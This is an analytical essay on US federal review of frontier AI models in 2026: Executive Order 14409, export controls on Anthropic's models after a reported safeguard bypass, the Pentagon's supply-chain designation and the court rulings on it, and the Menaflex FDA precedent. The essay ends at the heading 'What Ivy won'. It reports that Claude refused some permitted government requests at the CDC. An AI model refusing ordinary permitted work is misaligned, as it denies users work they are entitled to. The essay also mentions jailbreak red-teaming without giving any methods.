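President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns the defence of government networks, but section 3 sets out a new system for examining advanced models before release. The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified way of measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers.

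Under section 3(a), classified tests are used to determine when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence agency, makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and others as appropriate. It is slightly unclear whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model, but the NSA director presumably does both. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish anything.

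Section 3(b) sets out the framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The public release may come some time after this limited one. Access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The order has no provision for what should happen if the government finds something alarming during the access period.

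Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This differs sharply from Hassett's comparison four weeks earlier with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can lawfully sell it. In practice, developers may feel less free than the text suggests, given the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the same year.

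CAISI does not appear in the order. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work, and the Commerce Department is only consulted, through the director of NIST. CAISI's mission is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the most consequential federal judgement about a model's cyber capabilities now rests with a different agency that works mostly in secret. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear who would do the technical work and how the government would pay for it. It warned that the scheme could miss important models if developers declined to take part or officials set the criteria too narrowly.

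### A favourable result under section 5(c)

Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the United States. Most executive orders contain this clause, including Biden's 2023 order, but for a developer who has received a good result, it is one of the most important parts of the text.

It is unclear what would count as a good result under the order. The NSA decides whether a model is covered based on how capable it is at cyber tasks, not on whether it is safe. A model below the threshold might still help someone make a biological weapon, and one above it might have excellent safeguards. At most, a developer could expect a finding that its model is not covered, or an informal indication that the government had looked at a covered model and raised no objection.

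If the NSA told a developer in March that its model was not covered, the agency could still lower the threshold or test the model again in April, and the order would not entitle the developer to notice or a hearing. The finding would not stop another agency from acting under its own legal powers, or protect the developer from a lawsuit if the model caused harm. It would also lack the protection that the APA gives to licences. A developer that argued it had relied on the government's assurance would probably lose, because courts very rarely hold the federal government to informal assurances.

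Section 5(c) preserves any rights under other laws. If an agency later restricted the model under some other power, the developer could challenge the restriction under the APA or the Constitution. The developer might use the March finding as evidence and, under *Fox*, demand a fuller explanation for the change. But it would need to get a classified assessment before a judge, and the agency could reply that a cyber test did not measure the danger it was now acting on. The agency might also not be the one that made the finding, in which case it would have no earlier position of its own to explain. A favourable result might therefore support a developer's challenge, but it gives the developer no right to keep selling the model.

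### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was finished, having met the deadline two days before. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The administration also declined to release the framework itself, which is unclassified, or to disclose who had seen it and when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and staff from leading technology companies went through the framework at the White House the day after the announcement.

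Three people familiar with the policy told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that it does not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to the article, these models did not yet match the best American ones. The exemption still seems odd, because testing before release should be at least as valuable for open-weight models as for others. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but cannot recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

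CAISI has published reports this year on models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, which the framework reportedly exempts because they are open-weight. For the American models the framework targets, both the rules and the test results are secret.

In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the large companies had read it, while open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unreleased. It was still unreleased on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It appears not to have been made public since.

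If the NSA published its benchmarks, attackers could learn which techniques the government considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models on the questions, which might make the tests useful for less time. These are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret, but they do not explain why the administration should withhold the framework, which it has chosen not to classify. Publishing the framework would let outsiders see how long the reviews last, who takes part and what companies agree to, without revealing any test questions.

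### What a successor would inherit

Federal testing has arguably proved durable. The 2024 agreements could have ended at any time under the new administration, but they didn't. By May 2026 five leading developers had agreements, up from two, and CAISI had done far more tests than the few it has published. The practice probably lasted partly because it was inexpensive and nobody had to act on the results. Officials who opposed regulation could keep it without contradicting themselves, and they had an obvious use for it once a model like Mythos appeared.

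The case is much weaker for any particular result. The 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had legal force, and it lost its practical use when Anthropic retired the model. It still has some value as evidence, because a historian or a later official can read what the institutes tested, see how the model compared with others, and run the public cybersecurity challenges on a newer model. The published record is thin, but it shows that o1 solved more of those challenges than earlier models had.

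An unpublished result is less likely to last. It cannot bind a later administration, because nothing in the agreements or the order gives it legal effect, and secrecy removes most of the political pressure that might otherwise keep it in place. If a new administration called a model safe after the NSA had privately found it dangerous, or the reverse, outsiders would not know that the government had changed its position, so they could not ask for an explanation. A court would have no reason to demand one unless someone who knew about the earlier finding sued.

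A successor could still use such a result. The NSA would normally keep its test records when a president leaves office, and a new official with the right clearance could read them. Their usefulness depends on details that are easy to lose, such as which version of the model the agency tested, whether its safeguards were on, and how much time the testers had. Confidentiality terms with the developer might also limit who can use the results and for what purpose. If staff leave and directors change every few months, as at CAISI, there may be nobody left to explain a score when the records are incomplete.

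The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept conclusions about AI on "institutional faith" when they could have verifiable evidence. Much the same applies to a new government. If it distrusts the officials who tested a model, a classified file that gives only their verdict is unlikely to persuade it, and it will probably want to test the model again. By then the developer may no longer offer that model.

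## Two federal actions against Anthropic in 2026

The federal government acted against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, twice in 2026, after federal officials had tested or cleared its products. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, about eight months after awarding it a contract worth up to $200 million. In June the Commerce Department restricted two new models three days after their launch, then lifted the last of the restrictions 18 days later. Donald Trump was president throughout, so no election can explain either reversal. If a government can reverse its own determination within days, a similar reversal after an election may result less from the new officials than from the lack of any law protecting the determination.

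### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June case is the simpler of the two. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as a version of Fable 5 without some of its safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable to the public but routed certain questions on cybersecurity and biology to a different model. It reserved Mythos for invited organisations working on cybersecurity.

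According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and the company's staff together spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards. None found a "universal" jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden cyber abilities. But the tests were voluntary and gave Anthropic no right to keep selling the model.

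At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models by foreign nationals, abroad or in the United States. Commerce imposed this as an export licence requirement under 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The provision lets the department impose interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, simply by informing a company that it needs a licence. American export law also treats the release of technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer to be sure of complying, so Americans lost access too, although the order did not cover them.

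The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's cyber safeguards. It replied that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, and the letter contained no evidence that outsiders could use to check it.

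The disagreement seems to have been mostly about how strong the safeguards had to be. Anthropic had warned at launch that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and it argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop new releases across the industry. Officials may have thought that even a narrow jailbreak was too dangerous in a model this capable. Neither side could point to a published rule that set the standard.

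Commerce relaxed the control in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" in addressing the risks, and he cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable remained restricted until 30 June, when Commerce withdrew the restrictions entirely. Lutnick then wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

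The model with fewer safeguards thus came back first, which is understandable because officials could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public. It is harder to tell why Fable became acceptable four days later. Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government, and Lutnick's post did not explain it.

Bove reports that when the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so that they could look for weaknesses, and to set up research teams to keep its models in line with government priorities. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. Anthropic presented these commitments as its own initiatives. It is unclear whether the government could enforce them, or would reimpose the controls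 if the company broke one.

Anthropic never got a hearing. It negotiated instead, and its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials. This was probably lawful, because Congress exempted such export controls from most of the APA, including notice and comment, the protection for licences and the usual grounds for judicial review. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute, but Commerce lifted these controls before any court ruled on them. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted Congress to create that power by statute, with a process "grounded in technical facts".

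The same exemptions made it easy for the government to drop its finding of danger. Commerce could impose the control by letter within hours and withdraw it the same way, without publishing the evidence for either decision. The finding had legal force for 18 days, and a later administration would learn almost nothing from the public record about whether Fable had been dangerous.

### GPT-5.6 and the dispute over licensing

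The controls soon affected another developer. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would first preview its new model, GPT-5.6, to selected partners whom the government had approved. Wingrove and Metz report that OpenAI limited the release at the administration's request and expected to release the model more widely within weeks. The government later cleared the model. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but it had just seen Commerce force a competitor to switch off two models. Because the government had only made a request, OpenAI had no order to challenge in court.

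Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed ten days before the letter to Anthropic, disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models. Critics can reasonably answer that a form of licensing arrived anyway, because Anthropic needed an official's agreement before it could restore its models, OpenAI sought the same before its launch, and the government approved the first customers in both cases. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Bove noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while at risk of the government turning off its models again. A developer in that position may well submit its next model for review even though no rule requires it.

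But the administration has not told every developer to apply for permission. It restricted two named models and asked for a limited release of a third, while other companies remained free to launch theirs. Congress also authorised export controls, so Just Security's objection that a licence needs authority from Congress is harder to make against them. The open legal question is whether a power over exports can justify an order that also shut out American users.

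A licence normally protects a developer against sudden withdrawal, and that protection matters more to the developer than the label. Anthropic and OpenAI had to wait for an official to agree, which is one of the main burdens of a licensing system, but neither received an approval that it could defend if the next official tried to withdraw it.

### The failed negotiations with the Pentagon

Anthropic held formal approvals before its dispute with the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputed. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency,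 authorised Claude at the highest levels of cloud security for unclassified information. The two-year contract followed in July. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the department did not treat these prohibitions as a security risk.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include wording similar to the Pentagon's request.

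Anthropic's objections were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in domestic surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

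The Pentagon objected to a private company having a veto over lawful military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

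The department also had a practical worry that Anthropic might make its software stop working. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable the software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood what happened.

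Amodei publicly refused the new term on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and made a formal determination of risk on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

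Government lawyers later gave up the broadest of these statements. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explains that they abandoned the ban on all commercial activity during argument in the California case, leaving it without legal effect. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they also accepted that one of the designations did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or from using it under a general licence to write military software.

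### The San Francisco ruling

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers military purchasing for national security systems and defines the risk as coming from "an adversary". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers information technology more broadly and applies to "any person". All challenges under the 2018 Act must be filed in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

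| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they may do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit only |
| Interim decision | Court blocked the designation in March | Court refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
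| Ruling | Against the Pentagon, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by 2–1 |
| Days from filing to ruling | 171 | 200 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and the Fifth Amendment by not giving the company a hearing first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk, and that the designation was arbitrary and capricious.

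The government's evidence was weak. Its whole justification was Michael's four-page memorandum, which he wrote after two of the three actions that Anthropic was challenging. The memorandum relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the military had installed it. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press.

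Judge Lin also compared the designation with the government's other conduct. Days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national defence. Just afterwards, the department was still negotiating with Anthropic and told the company they were "very close". By August, officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model in several sensitive areas. The judge concluded that nobody who really feared sabotage would have acted this way. This reasoning seems persuasive about sabotage, but it is weaker against the narrower worry that a supplier might refuse to support a particular mission.

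### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 Act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority's main step was to read the statute as covering open and well-meant restrictions. Under the Act, a supply chain risk is the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining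 to grant or allow it, neither of which requires a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good, but held that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

Katsas then applied this reading to the facts. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the D.C. Circuit found that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The argument over the foreign operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military could not keep using old versions forever.

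The two courts' records leave it unclear how much Claude's past refusals prove. In San Francisco, the government repeatedly cited Claude's refusal of some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The district court found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that nothing suggested malice or even negligence. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, such innocent refusals could still count as evidence of risk.

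The Act also requires the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The Pentagon could perhaps have banned Claude only from missions where a refusal would matter. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over the delay and expense of examining every use by every main contractor.

The Act normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the agency decides, but lets the agency delay both for an urgent national security reason. Anthropic argued that there was no urgency. The majority held that any error was harmless, because the department sent its supporting materials on 19 March, received Anthropic's response and refused on 3 June to reconsider. It rejected, for similar reasons, Anthropic's claim that the Constitution entitled it to an earlier hearing. The majority in effect treated a hearing after the decision as roughly equal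 to one before it, although an official who has already announced a decision has more reason to defend it.

The courts disagreed most sharply over the First Amendment. Judge Lin had found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects the company's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. The events partly support both readings, since the dispute began over the contract, but the president and Hegseth publicly attacked the company when it ended. The outcome depended partly on how far each court trusted the government's stated reason, and the D.C. Circuit majority stressed the deference it owes to national security assessments.

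In dissent, Judge Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and from the history of the Act, which Congress passed to deal with subversion and deception. On her reading, an honest supplier that openly enforces its contract does not "manipulate", because it neither subverts nor deceives. She also warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when the words Congress used supported the opposite reading.

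Henderson probably gives the better account of what Congress intended, while the majority can rely on the words "any person" and the lack of an explicit hostility requirement. But under the majority's reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests is manipulating the product to deny a function. Building in stronger safeguards may therefore make it easier to call a supplier a risk.

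The ruling is also hard to use as evidence that Claude is more dangerous than its rivals. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Rao described the technology as "a fundamental black box" and Judge Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. Those are fair concerns, but they apply to every large AI model, as the government had conceded in California. A buyer who reads that Claude is a supply chain risk learns mainly that Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about its use.

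Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when there is no sign of hostility. The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Anthropic could also go to the Supreme Court, and WIRED expects that appeals in both cases could last for years, according to Bot Mutiny.

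### What the courts protected

Court review preserved much of Anthropic's other business. Judge Lin issued an interim order within weeks, in March, and her final ruling set aside the section 3252 designation. The surviving designation is narrower than what Hegseth first announced. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the department's letter limited it to Pentagon purchases. Contractors can therefore sell Claude-based products to banks or hospitals without losing their military work.

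The courts did not restore what Anthropic had gained in 2025. Even Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier, so a complete victory would not have brought the contract back. The 18 months of vetting could not keep Claude in use at the Pentagon, but it gave Anthropic useful evidence. The department had granted a clearance while the disputed restrictions were in force, so its later claim that those restrictions were a security threat looked like an unexplained change of position, which courts look for under the Supreme Court's decision in *Fox*.

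Both cases moved quickly for litigation of this kind, but the D.C. Circuit still took 200 days to rule, even after expediting its case. The 180 days allowed for removing Claude had run out about three weeks earlier. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing military needs during an active conflict against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic had put its possible losses at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A smaller developer might have gone out of business before getting a ruling.

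The national security statutes weakened judicial review. The 2018 Act let the Pentagon act before hearing from Anthropic, and its broad definition left the judges with less to check. The export control law went further and removed the ordinary APA grounds for a challenge. Having two statutes also helped the government, because it could keep Claude out of the Pentagon under one even though it lost under the other.

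A later defense secretary could still drop the designation and buy Claude again, as easily as Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable. The majority's interpretation of the Act would be harder to undo. Unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it, later administrations could use it against any supplier whose safeguards they dislike.

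## The Menaflex knee implant, a clearance withdrawn after a change of administration

Unlike Anthropic in 2026, ReGen Biologics, a New Jersey manufacturer, once had formal federal permission to sell its product. The FDA cleared the company's Menaflex knee implant in December 2008, a month before President Obama took office. Under Obama, the agency decided the clearance had been a mistake and withdrew it in March 2011. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the FDA had used the wrong procedure, but did not decide whether the agency was right about the implant.

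Menaflex is a crescent of collagen taken from cattle. A surgeon trims it to size and stitches it into the meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the knee, where it is meant to act as a scaffold for new tissue. In the usual operation, a partial meniscectomy, the surgeon cuts away the torn cartilage and puts nothing in its place.

### Two routes to market

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, as Judge Brett Kavanaugh explains in *Ivy Sports Medicine, LLC v. Burwell* (2014). A new device starts in Class III, the strictest, and its maker must normally obtain premarket approval, which takes extensive clinical research. The maker can avoid this by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already in Class I or II. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technology or evidence that it is as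 safe and effective. This route is called a 510(k), after a section of the statute. By one estimate cited in the case, the FDA spent about 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on a premarket approval.

A device cleared in this way can serve as the predicate for another, so small differences add up over time. FDA staff call this "predicate creep". According to the FDA's *Review of the ReGen Menaflex* (2009), an internal investigation, surgical meshes were originally used for tasks such as hernia repair. From the 1990s the agency also cleared them for anal fistulas, the spine and the rotator cuff of the shoulder. ReGen eventually cited 11 predicates, using the shoulder meshes to show that a mesh could go into a joint and the fistula meshes to show that it could fill a gap.

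ReGen had begun to apply for premarket approval in 2004, but early results from its trial did not show that Menaflex worked better than a partial meniscectomy. ReGen switched to the 510(k) route in December 2005. The FDA turned down its first submission in July 2006 and its second in August 2007. In the second refusal, the FDA noted that patients with the implant had more tissue in the meniscus a year after surgery (73% of the full amount, against an assumed 50% without it), but did no better on pain, function or X-rays.

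### The clearance

In December 2007, New Jersey's two senators and two of its representatives wrote to the FDA on ReGen's behalf. FDA commissioner Andrew von Eschenbach met with the company the next month. The head of the agency's legislative office later told FDA investigators that the pressure from Congress was the most extreme he had seen.

Daniel Schultz, who ran the FDA's device centre, suggested a third submission, and ReGen filed it in July 2008. The reviewers again recommended refusal. Donna-Bea Tillman, the head of device evaluation, also recommended refusal, and pointed out in her *Memorandum to the Record* (2008) that the implant would be the first surgical mesh for repairing the meniscus. Schultz then asked a panel of outside experts for advice, which was very unusual for a 510(k).

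Von Eschenbach wanted the panel to meet in about half the usual time, so its members had one week to read the papers instead of three to five weeks. ReGen complained that the reviewers were biased, and Schultz agreed to bar them from speaking, although nobody had investigated the complaint. The official who presented for the FDA had learned of the submission only a few weeks earlier, though he could consult the reviewers during breaks. His own scientists had separately recommended refusal.

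The panel met on 14 November and generally found Menaflex as safe and effective as its predicates, which was a low standard. One member said he knew of no evidence that the shoulder meshes were particularly effective, so he considered Menaflex "at least as equivalent, if not better."

Schultz gave the reviewers two days to reconsider. None of them changed their recommendation, but Tillman changed hers. She later told investigators that she had sensed the commissioner wanted a result in ReGen's favour, and that she felt obliged to support Schultz once he had decided. Schultz denied that anyone had coerced him. Another official remembered von Eschenbach advising him to follow the panel because "this is going to blow up." Von Eschenbach declined to be interviewed. Schultz signed the clearance on 18 December and two days later finished the memorandum explaining it. Neither he nor Tillman answered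 the reviewers' objections in their memoranda.

### The investigation and the withdrawal

On 6 March 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on its front page that lobbying had driven the clearance, and Senator Charles Grassley contacted the FDA the same day. ReGen shipped its first implants in April. At the end of that month the FDA's acting commissioner, Joshua Sharfstein, ordered the internal investigation, and the agency published the results on 24 September. BioCentury reported in *FDA to reevaluate Menaflex approval process* (2009) that Menaflex stayed on the market while a new team reviewed the science.

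The investigators found no sign that anyone had told the reviewers to change their recommendations, and they thought the panel had suitable expertise. But Schultz and Tillman had recorded so little of their reasoning that the investigators could not tell how much the pressure had mattered. They raised "serious questions" about the integrity of the review without concluding that anyone had compromised it. Jeffrey Shuren, one of the three officials who oversaw the report, told reporters that the integrity of the process "was compromised in this case", though he added that the FDA had no basis to question the implant's safety. Shuren had by then succeeded Schultz, and would decide whether to reverse a clearance he had already criticised in public.

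The investigation also found that in 2008 the FDA's own lawyers had backed an argument ReGen had been making for some time. They advised that a device under 510(k) review must be compared with its predicates, not with the standard treatment, and that the applicant need not prove it benefits patients. Menaflex might therefore have qualified for clearance even if it did patients little good. The advice did not address the reviewers' other objection, that Menaflex replaced missing tissue, whereas the predicates only reinforced existing tissue. The reviewers also doubted that Menaflex could be compared with other meshes that had never had to bear weight inside a joint.

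In December 2009 the new team agreed with them that Menaflex was a replacement and had no valid predicate. A second outside panel, in March 2010, generally considered the implant safe but had some doubts about whether it worked. On 14 October 2010 Shuren told ReGen that the clearance had been an error and that he intended to rescind it.

ReGen Biologics' *Device Manufacturer Says Politics, Not Science is Driving FDA's Actions* (2010) gave the company's reply. Its chief executive, Gerald Bisbee, called it "totally unbelievable" that the FDA should find a new intended use four years after two senior officials had told ReGen it could use the 510(k) route. He had also told Medical Device Daily that Schultz's record of the decision was more complete than the records behind over 95% of 510(k)s.

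According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's decision in *Ivy Sports Medicine, LLC v. Sebelius* (2013), the FDA offered ReGen a hearing in January 2011. The company declined because it thought the agency had no authority to hold one and that a hearing would be futile. The FDA rescinded the clearance on 30 March, which put Menaflex back in Class III and took it off the market. ReGen filed for bankruptcy nine days later.

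The change of administration mattered because new leaders ordered the investigation and made the final decision. But it is hard to call the reversal partisan. The New Jersey legislators who had pressed a Republican administration to act were all Democrats, and Grassley, who complained to a Democratic one, is a Republican. FDA reviewers had also been raising the scientific objections since 2006, before the new government took office. The new leaders could work from the reviewers' detailed memoranda, whereas the official explanation for the clearance was thin.

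### Whether the FDA could reconsider

ReGen sued, and Ivy Sports Medicine, a company founded in late 2011, took over the implant and the case. Ivy's main argument was that the FDA had no power to withdraw a clearance in this way, regardless of the science. If that was right, the withdrawal was unlawful even if the FDA had good reasons of the kind courts require under *State Farm* and *Fox*.

The statute did not expressly allow the FDA to withdraw a 510(k) clearance, but courts generally assume that an agency with the power to make a decision can also reconsider it within a reasonable time. The D.C. Circuit wrote in 1950 that the "power to reconsider is inherent in the power to decide." Without that power, an agency might have to wait for Congress to fix its obvious mistakes.

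This inherent power rests on an assumption about what Congress wanted, so an agency cannot use it where Congress has provided another way to correct mistakes. The D.C. Circuit had applied that limit in *American Methyl Corp. v. EPA* (1984), after the Environmental Protection Agency allowed a company to sell a blend of petrol and methanol and then tried to revoke its permission. The court ruled against the agency because the Clean Air Act already contained a procedure for taking a harmful fuel off the market.

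Ivy argued that device law worked the same way. Section 360c(e) of title 21 let the FDA change a device's class "based on new information", but only by regulation, which meant inviting public comment first, and the FDA had not done that. The agency replied that it had only corrected its finding of equivalence, and that the change of class followed from the correction.

Kavanaugh, joined by Judge Thomas Griffith, sided with Ivy on 26 September 2014. A device that loses its equivalence finding falls automatically into Class III, so in his view revoking the finding was the same as reclassifying the device. The FDA had conceded that it could have used section 360c(e) to take Menaflex off the market. If the agency could use its inherent power instead, it could often avoid the public comment that Congress required.

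The FDA also argued that the first decision was tainted. In *American Methyl* the judges had left open whether an agency could revoke an approval obtained through fraud or other misconduct. Judge Robert Wilkins of the district court had ruled for the FDA partly on this ground in April 2013, pointing to ReGen's private access to senior officials and the exclusion of the reviewers. Kavanaugh doubted that such an exception existed, and held that it would require a clear legal or ethical violation if it did. The FDA had not disciplined any senior leader over the review. Members of Congress had lobbied on both sides, which he regarded as part of their job.

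That part of the ruling matters most when a new government suspects that politics distorted an earlier approval. The suspicion may well be right, and the evidence that pressure affected the Menaflex clearance is fairly strong, though not conclusive. But pressure short of misconduct does not let officials skip the statutory procedure, even if the approval was badly made.

### The dissent

Judge Nina Pillard, dissenting, thought the majority had misread the statute. She pointed out that section 360c(e) dealt with new information, whereas the FDA was correcting a decision it thought wrong on the original evidence. The section did not mention equivalence findings, and the only changes it spelled out were from a stricter class to a looser one. Congress added moves from Class II to Class III in 2012, after the FDA had withdrawn the clearance. The FDA told the court that it had rescinded about 50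 equivalence findings and had never used this section to do so. It normally used the section for whole groups of devices.

She also worried that the ruling made mistaken clearances harder to correct than to make. The FDA clears devices quickly and without public comment, so it will make mistakes. Since any cleared device can become a predicate, an uncorrected mistake could start "a daisy chain of further errors."

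Pillard probably had the better reading of the text, but the FDA's concession made her position harder to defend. Kavanaugh thought their disagreement made little practical difference, because the FDA could still reclassify a device quickly and could skip public comment in some urgent cases. The timing supports him. The FDA took 27 months to withdraw the clearance, and in that time it appointed a new team and held a second panel, so a comment period need not have added much delay. Pillard's concern would be more serious if the agency had found a dangerous mistake within weeks and could not show that it was urgent enough to skip comment.

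Lawyers writing on JD Supra thought the ruling could be read narrowly, as a limit on rescinding 510(k) clearances, or more broadly, as a sign that courts were more willing to hear claims of FDA overreach. Neither reading helps an AI developer that has only a voluntary CAISI result, because no statute governs the withdrawal of such a result. If Congress created a formal approval for AI models, a clause on how to withdraw one would probably protect developers better than having no such clause, even if Congress included it to make withdrawal possible.

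### What Ivy won

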